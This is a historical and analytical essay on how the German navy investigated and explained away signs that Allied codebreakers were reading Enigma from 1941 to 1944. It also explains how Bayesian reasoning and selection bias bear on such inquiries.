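# How compromised organizations explain away evidence of espionage

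## What it means to explain away a compromise

A compromise is an adversary's continuing access to an organization's secrets, whether or not the organization knows of it. Navies have been compromised through their ciphers, intelligence services through their agents, and companies, including AI developers, through their computer networks. The victim usually sees only anomalies, which are observations that a compromise would explain but that may have another cause. For example, an enemy convoy turns away from an ambush, or an agent stops answering. Someone then has to explain the anomaly. Several organizations investigated anomalies at length, settled on the wrong cause, and kept using the channel that the adversary was reading.

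### A submarine at Tarafal Bay

In late September 1941, three German submarines had orders to meet in Tarafal Bay, a remote anchorage in the Cape Verde Islands. U-111, homeward bound, was to give torpedoes to U-68 and, the next night, take a sick petty officer off U-67. A British submarine, HMS *Clyde*, also came. The British Admiralty's *"U 111" Interrogation of Survivors* (1941) describes how *Clyde* met the first two boats outside the bay half an hour after midnight on the 28th. *Clyde* passed inches above U-111 as the German boat dived, then fired six torpedoes at U-68 and missed. Three hours later U-67 arrived and rammed *Clyde* in the stern. No boat sank, so the German crews could report the encounter by radio.

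Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, told his superiors in Berlin that either the enemy had got into the ciphers or somebody had committed treason, according to a Naval Submarine League digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan. The ciphers were those of Enigma, the rotor machine the German armed forces used to encipher their radio messages, with settings (keys) that changed regularly. The war diary of the Seekriegsleitung (1991), the naval war staff, lists the matter as the third agenda item for 29 September, after the poor gunnery of a ship that was not fit to sail. The officers discussed the security of their ciphers and the secrecy of their orders in detail.

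Dönitz's first guess was right. British codebreakers were by then reading U-boat messages less than two days after transmission. One message from U-111 had named the bay, and the Admiralty had sent *Clyde* to attack the boats there. Enigma stayed in service after the staff's inquiry, which finished on 24 October. The inquiry concluded that a single submarine sent against three boats "hardly indicated" a trap, as the Naval Submarine League digest puts it, and that *Clyde* had more likely been checking places where U-boats might resupply.

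### The rival explanations

There are at least six explanations, including Dönitz's two, and they differ a good deal in how hard they are on the people who have to accept them.

The worst possibility is a *broken system*, in which the adversary has defeated the cipher, network or procedure itself, exposing everyone who uses it. According to the historian Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, each branch of the German military, the police, the railway and the Nazi Party were using some variant of Enigma when the war began. If the Germans accepted that Enigma was broken, they also had to accept that the enemy held an unknown share of all that traffic and that the experts who had vouched for the machine were wrong. They would then have to give every user new machines or procedures in the middle of a war, and send the orders for the changeover by some channel other than the one under suspicion.

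*Physical compromise*, the capture or theft of a cipher machine, key list or credential, is much milder. Keys change, so a stolen list goes stale on a known date, and an early change of keys cuts the loss short. Somebody has to admit to losing the thing, but the design keeps its good name. (A captured machine without its keys ought to be harmless if the design is sound. Whether it is sound is, of course, the question.)

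A *traitor* is a person with legitimate access who passes secrets to the adversary. This explanation is painful because suspicion falls on colleagues, most of them innocent. The remedy is to find the person and shorten the distribution list, which leaves the system unchanged. After Tarafal Bay, the German staff remarked that far too many commands had access to the U-boat cipher then coming into use. They proposed cutting most of them off from U-boat traffic, which was sensible against a traitor but would do nothing to stop a codebreaker.

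Another explanation is that the information came from *the enemy's other sources*. In the U-boat war these included aircraft, sightings by merchant ships, agents watching harbours, and direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal without reading the message. If this is right, nobody inside the organization is at fault, and it needs only modest changes, such as transmitting less and patrolling farther out. The explanation is also hard to argue against because it is nearly always true in part. The British did find some U-boats by direction finding, for example.

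A *benign fault* is an error or malfunction that no adversary caused, such as a garbled message or a badly configured server. An organization that accepts this explanation has to repair the fault. *Chance* is the simplest form of the same idea, in which nothing went wrong. An example is the explanation that *Clyde* and the U-boats happened to pick the same bay. An organization that accepts chance as the explanation doesn't have to do anything.

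The disruption each explanation would cause influences which one a tired committee prefers, though it has no bearing on which is true. An officer who reports that a system has been compromised causes an upheaval on evidence that probably cannot prove his case, whereas one who reports that the enemy is good at direction finding prompts a memorandum on radio discipline.

### Noticing, examining, and keeping the system

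An organization explains away a compromise when its people notice an anomaly, examine it, and attribute it to a cause that lets them keep using the compromised system. This is only one kind of error. A navy that mistakenly decides its cipher is broken and needlessly replaces it has also made an error, but it has not left an intruder in place.

Explaining away a compromise also differs from failing to notice it. An organization that misses the signs has a detection problem, which more lookouts or better logs may fix. Where people explain the signs away, more lookouts only give the same people more signs to dismiss. Ratcliff finds both failings in German intelligence, which missed numerous clues but also held numerous investigations. The investigators blamed the leaks on every other possible source, including their own radio operators, and concluded each time that the enemy could not regularly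 read Enigma. Explaining signs away seems harder to fix than missing them, because every inquiry that clears the system leaves a reassuring report for the next person who has doubts.

An organization can tighten access, change keys early and lecture its operators, and still be explaining away a compromise if the adversary can still read its messages. Precautions alone therefore don't show whether an organization is explaining a compromise away.

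### How clues add up

The strength of a clue depends on how likely it would be under each possible explanation. The argument that a lone submarine hardly indicated a trap covers only one explanation. It rests on the fair point that the British would surely have sent more than one boat if they had read the signals, but it leaves out how likely a British submarine was to turn up in that bay on that night if nobody had read them.

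The *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a British navy reading the signals would send a lone submarine one time in ten, and that a routine patrol would bring one to Tarafal Bay on the right night one time in a thousand. The ratio is then 100 in favour of a broken cipher over chance, even though a lone submarine was an unlikely response. A traitor's report would have brought *Clyde* to the bay just as well, so the ratio between a broken cipher and a traitor is about 1, and the clue does almost nothing to help choose between them. Dönitz could therefore reasonably set chance aside and still be left with both a broken cipher and a traitor as explanations.

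Bayes' rule tells an investigator how far a clue should move an opinion. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a staff thinks there is a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that its cipher is broken. This starting estimate is the *prior*. A clue then arrives that is three times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%. Three more clues of the same strength, each independent of the others, raise the odds to 81 to 19.

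| Clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Probability of a broken cipher, prior of 5% | Probability of a broken cipher, prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.0009% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.0027% |
| 4 | 81% | 0.0081% |

Now suppose the four clues arrive months apart and each gets its own inquiry. The first inquiry starts with a 5% chance that the cipher is broken, raises it to 14%, and correctly concludes from the evidence it has that the cipher is probably safe. If each later inquiry also starts from 5%, it will reach the same conclusion. Each will have judged its own clue correctly, but the staff will have four reports that the cipher is probably safe when the four clues together make the odds four to one that it is broken.

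"Probably safe" is a poor test for whether to keep using a cipher. Suppose a broken cipher would do ten times as much harm as replacing it, and replacement would prevent that harm. Replacement is then worthwhile once the probability that the cipher is broken passes 10%, and one clue is enough to raise it that far.

The right-hand column shows a staff that is all but certain its cipher cannot be broken. After four clues, it still puts the chance of a break at about one in 12,000. It would need thirteen such clues to think a break more likely than not, and if its prior were exactly zero, no number of clues would change its estimate. An inquiry by such a staff has little point, since its initial conviction will determine the result.

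One source of such priors was advertising. Ratcliff notes that Enigma's manufacturer advertised over 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter typed, which people used to punch cards and tabulators took as a sign of extraordinary security. But the number measures only the labour of trying every possibility, and the British codebreakers found shortcuts, for instance by exploiting messages that German operators had repeated word for word in several keys. The Germans could have formed a better prior by asking how other people's ciphers had fared. In September 1942 British interrogators recorded a U-boat radioman telling a fellow prisoner, a commando, that the Germans had often cracked the British code but that the British would never crack the German navy's. In the Naval Submarine League digest, the commando replies that everyone says that about their own code.

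### When the multiplication fails

The rise from 5% to 81% is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that once it is settled whether the cipher is broken, one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. If clues share another cause, their ratios must not simply be multiplied. The ratio for the second clue has to be calculated with the first taken as given, and it may fall close to 1. For example, if four convoys avoid the same patrol line in one week, a single reconnaissance flight over that line could account for all four. They then count as roughly one clue, and the probability is nearer 14%.

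This caveat helps a sceptic who has one good rival explanation for all the anomalies. It is less help to an inquiry that explains each anomaly differently, blaming one on a sighting, another on a lost key list and the rest on bad luck, because all of those explanations would have to be true at once.

The adversary can also influence the likelihood ratios. *Ultra* was the Allied name for intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy messages. Ratcliff writes that Allied commanders could use it only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a direction-finding fix or a prisoner's interrogation. The rule was meant to make each Allied success look about as likely without codebreaking as with it. A well-managed compromise can therefore be expected to produce weak clues. A likelihood ratio of 1 is no reason for alarm, but a staff that treats it as reassurance is making a mistake, because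 it leaves the odds of a compromise unchanged.

### The cases nobody hears about

Captain Heinz Bonatz was a former head of the B-Dienst, the German navy's radio intelligence service, which read several British and Allied codes. In a history published in 1970, he maintained that the Allies had never regularly read Enigma. According to Ratcliff, one of his reasons was that they would have disclosed it by then. A Polish book had claimed three years earlier that Enigma was broken, but former German officers dismissed the claim and historians did not follow it up. The British government admitted in 1974 that the Allies had regularly read Enigma. Until then, a list of organizations that had rightly trusted their ciphers could have included the German navy.

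This selection problem affects everything that can be learned from past cases. Historians know only the compromises that came to light. The record omits those still running, and it also omits correct dismissals, because an office that looks into an odd event, blames the weather and turns out to be right gives historians nothing to write about. On the figures above, a staff that dismissed every lone clue would be right about 86 times in 100, but histories would cover only the other 14. In computer security, most alerts come from harmless activity, so the imbalance is usually greater.

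The known cases can show how evidence comes to be wrongly dismissed and which arguments persuaded people to dismiss it, but not how often dismissals are wrong. An explanation is not bad just because it appears in a famous failure, since other staffs may have blamed direction finding and been right.

The record also overrepresents the losers of wars. Ratcliff worked partly from captured German documents, and historians can follow the German navy's reasoning about Enigma so closely because Germany could not keep its files secret.

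## The German navy's inquiries into Enigma, 1941 to 1944

The German naval staff ruled out a broken cipher before it had investigated. Early in September 1941 Dönitz, whose patrol lines kept missing convoys, asked whether the British might be reading his signals. On 19 September the staff assured him that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", according to the Naval Submarine League digest, though it also authorized extra precautions and a full investigation. The investigation became urgent nine days later, when Dönitz learned of the encounter at Tarafal Bay.

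Rear Admiral Erhard Maertens led the 1941 inquiry. He also headed the naval communications service, which was responsible for the navy's ciphers, so a finding that the enemy had broken Enigma would have implicated his own department. The service was still responsible for the ciphers' security after he left. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a study by the US Navy's codebreaking organization, OP-20-G, lists the service's sections in late 1944. One handled German ciphers and their security, another did radio intelligence against the Allies, and Rear Admiral Ludwig Stummel, who had been Maertens's subordinate in 1941, commanded both.

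In 1944, German army cryptographers studied the navy's Enigma procedures and judged them "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an American article that was secret for decades, quotes this verdict from a captured war diary.

### Four incidents in October 1941

The investigators collected the suspicious incidents, chose four, and asked which source had most probably produced each one.

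The staff began with an intercepted British message of 6 September. It gave what they called a "surprising representation" of U-boats in the southern Atlantic, when the boats were still on their way there and supposedly keeping radio silence. The staff found that the three boats had radioed their positions while west of Spain, and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker before they arrived. British summaries for other dates also matched what direction finding and sightings would have yielded. A competent plotter in London could have worked out the rest, and the staff was right to give the message little weight.

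The Tarafal Bay incident was harder to attribute to direction finding, which can show where a boat was when it transmitted but not where three boats intend to meet next week. The staff knew that U-111 had named the bay in a radio message a few days earlier. Maertens himself remarked that if the British had read that message, they would have tried to disrupt the meeting, which they had done. He then argued that they would hardly have botched so good a chance. But they botched it because of *Clyde*'s luck and shooting, which was little evidence of how the Admiralty knew where to send her. The staff preferred to think that a submarine had been checking likely resupply points, which was possible. Even so, a leak of some kind was the better explanation given what they knew, and their finding on Tarafal Bay is the only one of the four that looks unreasonable without hindsight.

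The third item was that the British had captured the supply ship *Gedania* and claimed to have taken U-570 intact, after an inexperienced captain and a crew with two months' training surrendered her. Either vessel might have given them an Enigma machine. The staff's cryptographers answered that both radio crews had had time to destroy the most important code books. If even one main element was missing, they said, the enemy would face a long process of trial and error "with little probability of success". British newspaper accounts suggested that U-570's crew did have time, and her tables expired at the end of October in any case.

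That was fair reasoning about those two ships, though it depended on what frightened men had done in their last minutes aboard. In December Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed the destruction of U-570's cipher material. The source may have been prisoners writing home in code, or the British may have planted the story. The staff did not know that a British boarding party had taken an Enigma machine from U-110 in May. The British had also captured cipher documents from German weather ships, and these finds allowed them to read U-boat signals by September. Physical compromise was therefore a correct explanation, but the staff had tested it on the wrong vessels.

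The last incident was a British directive of 17 September, which the Germans had decoded. It regulated shipping on either side of St Paul Rocks, where the North and South Atlantic meet, and it seemed to fit the U-boats' patrol pattern too well. The staff attributed the match to ship sightings, air reconnaissance over the U-boats' departure routes, the "excellent efficiency of British radio direction-finding" and good British staff work. It added that it could not rule out betrayal, because too many Germans had access to the codes. This explanation was also reasonable, though it gave the British plotters slightly too much credit.

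The staff could explain both of the British messages by direction finding and sightings, so it did not have to assume a new coincidence for each incident. It also had good reason to worry about spies, because whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, the Germans heard a burst of radio traffic from Allied agents.

The inquiry was weaker in its choice of incidents. Dönitz had originally complained about convoys, and all 15 Allied convoys that October got past his patrol lines. Comparing the number of convoys that turned away in time with the usual rate of interception would have given better evidence than four separate incidents. The staff might also have considered that it had the directive of 17 September only because its own codebreakers had read a British cipher.

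### Two dates and two changes

Accounts of the inquiry date the report to both 18 and 24 October 1941, but there seem to have been two documents. On the 18th, Maertens finished his assessment of the U-570 capture. He wrote that the enemy could not be reading current messages, but conceded on the next page that they could if they had found the machine and all the key documents intact. The overall verdict, which also covered Tarafal Bay, went to Dönitz on the 24th and concluded that the cipher did not appear to be broken.

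The staff also had some confidence in Triton, the new U-boat key, which some vessels were using by 5 October. The staff restricted it to eight naval commands and six U-boat flotillas. According to the digest, Triton kept the Allies from reading U-boat messages for the next year, but this account treats two changes made four months apart as one. Triton was at first a separate list of settings for the same three-rotor machine.

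The long blackout began on 1 February 1942, when the Atlantic boats started using Triton with a fourth rotor. The extra rotor stayed still while the operator typed, but he could set it in any of 26 positions. According to *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy study, this multiplied the number of possible settings by 26. The Allies did not break Triton in its new form until mid-December 1942.

### Radar takes the blame

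In January 1943 the U-boat command radioed that British naval units had orders to patrol the area where U-117 was to refuel other boats. The Germans knew this because they were reading a British cipher, according to the US Navy's *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*. As at Tarafal Bay, the British seemed to know where U-boats were due to meet, but this time the evidence was in Britain's own messages.

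In early February, about seven weeks after the Allies had broken back into Triton, Dönitz asked again whether his ciphers were secure. Maertens again concluded that they were. He now had two new pieces of evidence that the Allies could be learning about U-boat movements in other ways. Papers seized from French Resistance stations showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port and which way they turned. The Germans had also recovered a radar set from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of about 9.7 centimetres, so an aircraft could find a surfaced boat without alerting its crew. Dönitz accepted the argument and wrote in his war diary that, apart from "two or three doubtful cases", radar explained most of what the enemy knew about U-boat positions.

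Those doubtful cases deserved the closest study, because the sightings that radar explained would have looked the same whether or not the cipher was broken. Radar also has a limited range, so it could explain how an aircraft found a U-boat a few miles away but not why an aircraft carrier had come to that part of the ocean.

The U-boats sank many ships in March 1943, and Dönitz took this as proof that his signals were safe, although an enemy who reads a cipher late or with gaps will still lose battles. The Allies examined their own convoy cipher after the same battles, found it compromised, and replaced it in June. In May Dönitz lost so many boats that he withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic, and he again concentrated on countering radar. The naval command formed a separate radar section in August. It attributed the persistent rumours of broken codes to Allied propaganda aimed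 at the crews' morale.

### August 1943

By August the Allies had destroyed nearly all the supply submarines, many of them at refuelling points in mid-ocean, so boats in distant waters had to help one another. On 1 August U-185 radioed the position off Brazil where it would meet U-604, which an aircraft had crippled. The Americans read the message the same day.

Aircraft kept interrupting the meeting, and on the 4th the B-Dienst reported a U-boat lying motionless on the surface in the area. A third boat, U-172, joined on the 11th, but another aircraft appeared. The U-boat command then told U-172 to propose a new place using disguised map squares and the officers' procedure, in which an officer enciphered the text before the radio operator enciphered it again. This delayed the Allies by eight days. American aircraft still sank U-185 on its way home, at a refuelling point whose location the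 Allies had known three days in advance.

According to Meyer, the naval staff examined the meetings of early August and found that Allied forces had appeared at every one, a marked change from the period before. The staff considered whether the enemy had broken Enigma, but treated the idea as only "tentative".

On 10 August the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, passed on a report from its office in Switzerland that the Americans had been deciphering the orders sent to U-boats at sea for several months and were reading all of them. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014) prints the text, which names the source as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. In its war diary for that day, the naval staff called the claim "very improbable" but recorded that "a most careful check and investigation is again being made".

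The navy's security section replied that the enemy could not be reading Enigma messages continuously. It conceded that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, and as a precaution it ordered a change of settings under the keyword Andromeda.

The staff had reason to be sceptical of the report. It was second-hand, and it is unclear whether its source was a German agent or somebody who had talked to Swiss officials. But the Abwehr rated the source as its best in Washington, and the report arrived in the same fortnight that the Allies disturbed every meeting. Apart from the explanation the secretary gave, nothing obvious connected the secretary's talk in Washington with the aircraft off Brazil, so the two clues were nearly independent and the staff should have weighed them together.

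According to Meyer, the staff eventually accepted that the Allies had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943. It insisted that the Allies could have done so only by capturing all the cipher material and the current keyword, or by getting both from a traitor.

Some of the victims reasoned the same way. Hans Werner Kraus lost U-199 off Rio de Janeiro on 31 July while he was trying to arrange a meeting with another boat. He correctly concluded that the enemy knew what the message about the meeting said. In a letter home from an American prison camp, he hid a warning that blamed "Betrayal in Radio Control since message content meeting point known".

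### The tankers in the Indian Ocean

The worst alarm came in March 1944. Two surface tankers, *Charlotte Schliemann* and *Brake*, had been refuelling U-boats in the Indian Ocean. The British sank *Charlotte Schliemann* in February. U-532, the last boat to see her, then waited a month for *Brake*. It had not finished taking on supplies when it watched *Brake* sink on 12 March. Its captain, Junker, signalled that evening: "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised."

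That same morning the B-Dienst had warned of enemy interference with another meeting, 480 miles south of Cape Town, between U-178 and the former Italian submarine U-IT-22. When U-178 surfaced there, its crew found a large oil slick but not the other submarine.

Within 48 hours the navy was sending emergency settings. On 14 March it sent one with the cover name Maske (mask) to the supply boat U-488 and the three boats due to refuel from it. It also cancelled the position it had given them four days earlier in an ordinary officers' message. The new position was to follow in that emergency setting. Over the next four weeks the navy sent eight such settings, until every U-boat at sea had one.

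*German Naval Ciphers* includes a typical message, addressed to U-92. The captain had to form a four-letter rotor setting from the third letter of the first name of a certain lieutenant's mother, the second letter of the second watch officer's first name, the second letter of the physician's surname and the last letter of the third watch officer's. He then had to shift the plug connections by the first digit of a particular seaman's street address and destroy the message.

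Nobody could have found those answers in a captured key list, and few traitors in a headquarters would have known them. They gave much less protection against codebreakers. A codebreaker who had already recovered the officers' rotor order, ring settings and plug connections for that date had about 4.1 million combinations left to test (26⁴ rotor positions times nine possible first digits). That was a small search for the electrical machines the Allies were using.

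The navy meanwhile investigated the loss of the two tankers at length. The Americans learned the result from a German naval attaché's messages. The investigators had analysed their own radio transmissions in the area, the known efficiency of Allied radar, and stray radiation from the U-boats' receivers, which an enemy might pick up. They apparently concluded that the Allies could have located the ships by direction finding and analysis alone. That may have been possible, but the investigators needed to establish how likely the Allies were to find both tankers that way within a month, in one of the world's emptiest oceans, and whether a broken cipher made it more likely. The alarm died down, and the navy kept using the basic system.

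### Twenty-one meetings out of 48

The Americans worried that they had given themselves away, and tried to see the problem as the Germans might. They counted 48 major meetings that took place, according to the U-boats' messages from September 1943 to March 1944. The U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of them (44%). *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* judges this too irregular to have led the Germans to a firm conclusion, particularly as they believed that Allied patrols were everywhere except perhaps in the southern Indian Ocean.

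The count of 21 disturbed meetings out of 48 is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many the Allies would have disturbed without reading the signals. Two invented rates show the difference this makes. If ordinary patrols would have found one meeting in three, they would have disturbed 16 on average, and chance would produce 21 or more a little less than one time in ten, which is suspicious but does not rule out chance. If patrols would have found only one in ten, the average would be about five, and 21 would be almost impossible by chance.

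The staff could have estimated that rate from its own records by counting how often U-boats met the enemy in similar waters on days when they had no rendezvous. It could also have analyzed each ocean separately. Carriers and long-range aircraft made chance encounters common in the mid-Atlantic, so the disturbed rendezvous there were weak evidence. The few in the southern Indian Ocean were strong evidence, but the overall figure of 44% does not distinguish them from the rest.

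The 27 quiet meetings were also less reassuring than they looked. The Allies did not always break a day's settings in time or have ships nearby, so they could leave many meetings alone even while reading Enigma messages.

An exchange at the end of March shows how evidence could fit a broken cipher and direction finding equally well. The B-Dienst decrypted an American estimate of where submarines were at noon on the 30th. The U-boat command asked Herwartz, the captain of U-843, where he had been then and whether anyone had seen him. His reply showed that the estimate was very accurate and that no sighting he knew of could explain it. The Americans had decrypted his signal of 24 March and plotted his course forward from the position he gave. But a good bearing on the same transmission would have given them the same estimate, and the Germans could not rule out that explanation.

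### Explanations supplied by the Allies

The British required a second source before anyone acted on Ultra. At sea, this meant flying an aircraft where the U-boat's crew would see it before the attack. The crew then truthfully reported an aircraft, which the staff in Germany took as further evidence that radar was locating the boats. The British also disguised decrypts within their own government and forces. In the first years of the war, they passed them to people outside the secret as reports from "Boniface", a fictitious spy. If one of those reports had leaked, Berlin would have started looking for a traitor.

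The cover was imperfect. Meyer notes that the Allies did not always follow the rule when they attacked meetings at sea, and he describes the sinkings of *Brake* and U-IT-22 as "uncovered". In another slip, an American fleet commander took the precise estimate of Herwartz's position from a report based on decrypts and sent it out in a cipher the Germans could read. After each such operation, the Americans searched German messages for signs that the enemy had realized its ciphers were being read. A British assessment from around this time found that German naval authorities in the Adriatic and Aegean were pursuing a false explanation, but were alert enough that anything unusual might lead them to the right one.

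### What the Germans had right

These explanations were persuasive because most of them were true. Aircraft with radar found and sank U-boats, and so did ships that had picked up a boat's transmissions. How much decrypts contributed is disputed even for the supply submarines lost in 1943. Some were sunk at meetings that the Allies knew about from decrypts. Others, such as U-461 and U-462, were sunk in the Bay of Biscay, which boats from the French bases had to cross and Allied aircraft patrolled constantly, so blaming radar for those losses was at least partly right.

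The codebreaking was also intermittent. The British often read U-boat messages late or not at all until September 1943, when new American machines began reliably recovering the four-rotor settings. A German officer who tested the idea that the enemy read every message would have found weeks when the enemy plainly had not.

Ratcliff's *Search for Security*, a study of the surviving investigations, is harsher. It finds that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs of compromise. This fairly describes how they handled Tarafal Bay and the events of August 1943. It seems too severe for the two British messages of September 1941, which had a good ordinary explanation that the staff had checked.

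### Precautions against theft and treason

The navy's general regulations for Enigma were a 38-page pocket pamphlet, issued in 1941 and unchanged for the rest of the war. They dealt at length with safes, lists of holders and the destruction of documents, and the key sheets were printed in soluble ink. *German Naval Ciphers* points out that the regulations made no allowance for codebreaking when they explained what the machine's security depended on.

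The keyword changes, Andromeda among them, followed the same thinking. Each ship held a sealed envelope with a word inside. On a radioed order the officers opened it and used the letters of the word, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, to shift the printed settings. These specified the order of the rotors, the position of the lettered ring on each, and the pairs of letters joined by plugs. A codebreakers' history, quoted in *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States*, works through an example with the word DANZIG:

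| Part of the setting | Printed list | Letters applied | Setting in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotors (numbered 1 to 8) | 2, 7, 5 | D = 4 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Rings | B, Y, L | A = 1, N = 14, Z = 26 | C, M, L |
| Plug pairs | A/F, B/J, D/X | I = 9 | J/O, K/S, M/G |

An enemy who had the printed list but not the word had to try eight shifts of the rotors and 26 of the plugs, or 208 combinations. With an unknown key, he would have faced 336 rotor orders, each with some 140 trillion arrangements of the plugs. The change was therefore only a modest obstacle to a thief, and no special obstacle to a codebreaker, who worked out the settings from the messages. The navy had meant the procedure for emergencies, but used it routinely once losses at sea made it fear treason. When a new version called Venus came in at the time of the Normandy landings, the Americans guessed that it took its numbers from the same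 navigational tables as the previous version, and broke it in less than an hour.

One precaution did hurt Allied codebreaking. Late in 1944 the navy increasingly gave U-boats individual keys, again to limit the harm if one boat was captured. Each key carried so little traffic that breaking it took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma. The Allies solved two of these keys in April 1945, using messages repeated in the regular cipher, but never caught up with the rest.

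Meyer argues from such measures that the Germans acted from 1943 as if they knew a large codebreaking effort was under way. He also notes that they never made the simple changes that would have stopped it. In 1942, for example, the navy planned to adopt a reflector that its operators could rewire (the reflector sends the current back through the rotors), but did not introduce it. The Americans who read the navy's messages until the surrender found no evidence in them that the navy had ever believed a codebreaking attack was possible.

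### A false meeting place

When an inquiry could not decide between direction finding, treason and a broken cipher, the staff could have run a test. They could have radioed an order for submarines to meet at an empty spot in a remote sea, sent none, and had someone watch. If Allied ships had come, direction finding and radar could not have been the explanation, because there would have been no submarines to detect. That would have left only a broken cipher or a traitor, and if one trusted officer had composed and enciphered the message, there would have been very few possible traitors.

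None of the accounts of the inquiries of 1941, 1943 or 1944 mentions such a test. It would have had to be repeated many times, because even if the Allies had visited false meetings as often as they visited the 48 real ones, five in a row would have passed undisturbed about one time in 18. It would also have kept a submarine from attacking ships while it watched.

Herwartz's case suggests a simpler version of the test. If he had reported a position a hundred miles from his real one, the American estimate that the B-Dienst read a few days later would have shown whether the Americans were using direction finding, which locates the boat itself, or decrypts, which give the position its captain reported.

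The navy almost ran the test by accident. When it moved U-488's meeting on 14 March 1944, it abandoned a position that it had sent only in the suspect cipher. If the cancellation went out in a form the Allies could not read in time, anyone watching the old position might have learned whether the Allies were reading the cipher, but there is no record that anyone watched it.

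## What German cryptographers already knew about Enigma

When the German navy began its inquiries in 1941, the German army had known for nearly two years that foreigners had once read Enigma. Meyer reconstructs the story from captured files and from what German cryptanalysts told Allied interrogators after the war. The Germans called the affair *Fall Wicher*, the Wicher case, after the Polish codebreakers' name for their project, *Wicher* ("storm").

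### German messages in Polish hands

In late 1939, after conquering Poland, the Germans caught a group of Polish cryptanalysts in occupied Czechoslovakia. The Poles were carrying secret papers that included deciphered German messages. They told their interrogators that they had broken Enigma but did not reveal how. Other captured papers showed that the Warsaw cipher bureau had kept one section under extraordinary security and had paid two mathematics students from Posen unusually large salaries.

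The group's papers went to Captain Kempe at the army high command. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the separate high command of the armed forces, had helped develop the plugboard version of Enigma and would have been a good judge of them. But the two men were on bad terms. Kempe kept the papers and told Fenner only that they clearly showed Enigma had been broken. Even after the war, Fenner would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded. He thought they might occasionally have read a *depth*, a set of messages enciphered with the same settings, which a codebreaker can line up and compare.

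The army did investigate. That autumn it had set up its first unit for securing its own communications and recruited most of the unit's mathematicians from insurance companies. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) describes how three of these mathematicians, Carl Boehm, Hans Pietsch and Friedrich Steinberg, soon found a serious flaw, although they apparently had no experience of cryptology.

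The flaw was in how an operator told the recipient where to set the rotors. He chose three letters as the starting position, enciphered them twice, and sent the resulting six letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Across a day's messages, these pairs formed a pattern that depended on the rotors and that the plugs did not hide. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had noticed this eight years earlier.

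From 1 May 1940, army operators enciphered the three letters only once. At about the same time, the army increased the number of plug connections to ten pairs. Both changes made Enigma harder to break. The investigators doubted that the Poles had ever exploited the flaw, because an attacker would have needed either a special deciphering machine or a long punched-card operation. The attack did require such resources, but the Poles had built the machines. Ratcliff notes that they passed their techniques and their replicas of Enigma to the British and French before the German invasion.

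### From "read before the war" to "safe now"

In 1943 General Erich Fellgiebel, the head of the Signal Corps, ordered cryptanalysts to question the Polish prisoners again. Two officers in a camp at Hamburg turned out to have held senior posts in the Warsaw bureau. The Germans had arrested them in France in 1940 without discovering this.

Pietsch went to see them, and the German accounts of the visit differ. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, recalled that the Poles talked willingly because secrecy seemed pointless after so long. Colonel Mettig, who had run the army's codebreaking unit, said they refused to talk, and that the Abwehr had let them spend several days together beforehand, which gave them time to match their stories.

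In Buggisch's version, the officers confirmed that the Poles had read part of the German army's Enigma traffic for several years before 1939. The officers had been too senior to know how, and Pietsch "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", as Meyer quotes the account. They also said that a sudden German change had stopped the Poles, but they could not date it, so Pietsch could not tell whether it was the extra plugs of the late 1930s or the new procedure of 1940.

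The Germans concluded that foreigners had read some Enigma messages years earlier but that there was no current threat. They reasoned that the Poles had exploited a fault, either the doubled letters or careless operators who produced depths, and that the army had since corrected it. But nobody in Germany knew what the Poles had done, so the army could not show that the flaw it had repaired was the only one they had found. Some of the Polish work also remained useful after any change of procedure, because the Poles had worked out the wiring inside the rotors. The Germans never changed that wiring during the war, according to *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019).

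The German cryptographers had some grounds for confidence. After the fall of France, they searched for signs that the French had broken Enigma and found none. Files in the French Admiralty showed that British experts had come over to help with the naval version and that neither country had made progress. But the files were already out of date, because the British had kept working. The Wicher papers should have permanently lowered the cryptographers' confidence in Enigma. A small team in Warsaw had broken a machine that its designers trusted, so even after the repairs, a cryptographer could no longer reasonably put the chance of another break at one in a million.

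### Counting the keys

The designers trusted Enigma largely because it had so many possible settings. Miller quotes a German cryptographer who admitted that no cipher was unsolvable in theory but considered Enigma "virtually incapable of solution" if the army distributed its keys correctly. Ratcliff's *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) attributes this belief to neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines.

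Miller calculates how many settings a codebreaker faced with an ordinary three-rotor Enigma if he already knew the wiring:

| Part of the setting | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Ten plug cables, joining 20 of the 26 letters in pairs | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| Three rotors chosen from five, in order | 60 |
| Starting positions of the three rotors | 17,576 |
| Positions of the two rings that affect the rotors' movement | 676 |
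| All combinations | about 1.07 × 10²³ |

A device that tried a million settings a second would need about 3.4 billion years to get through them all.

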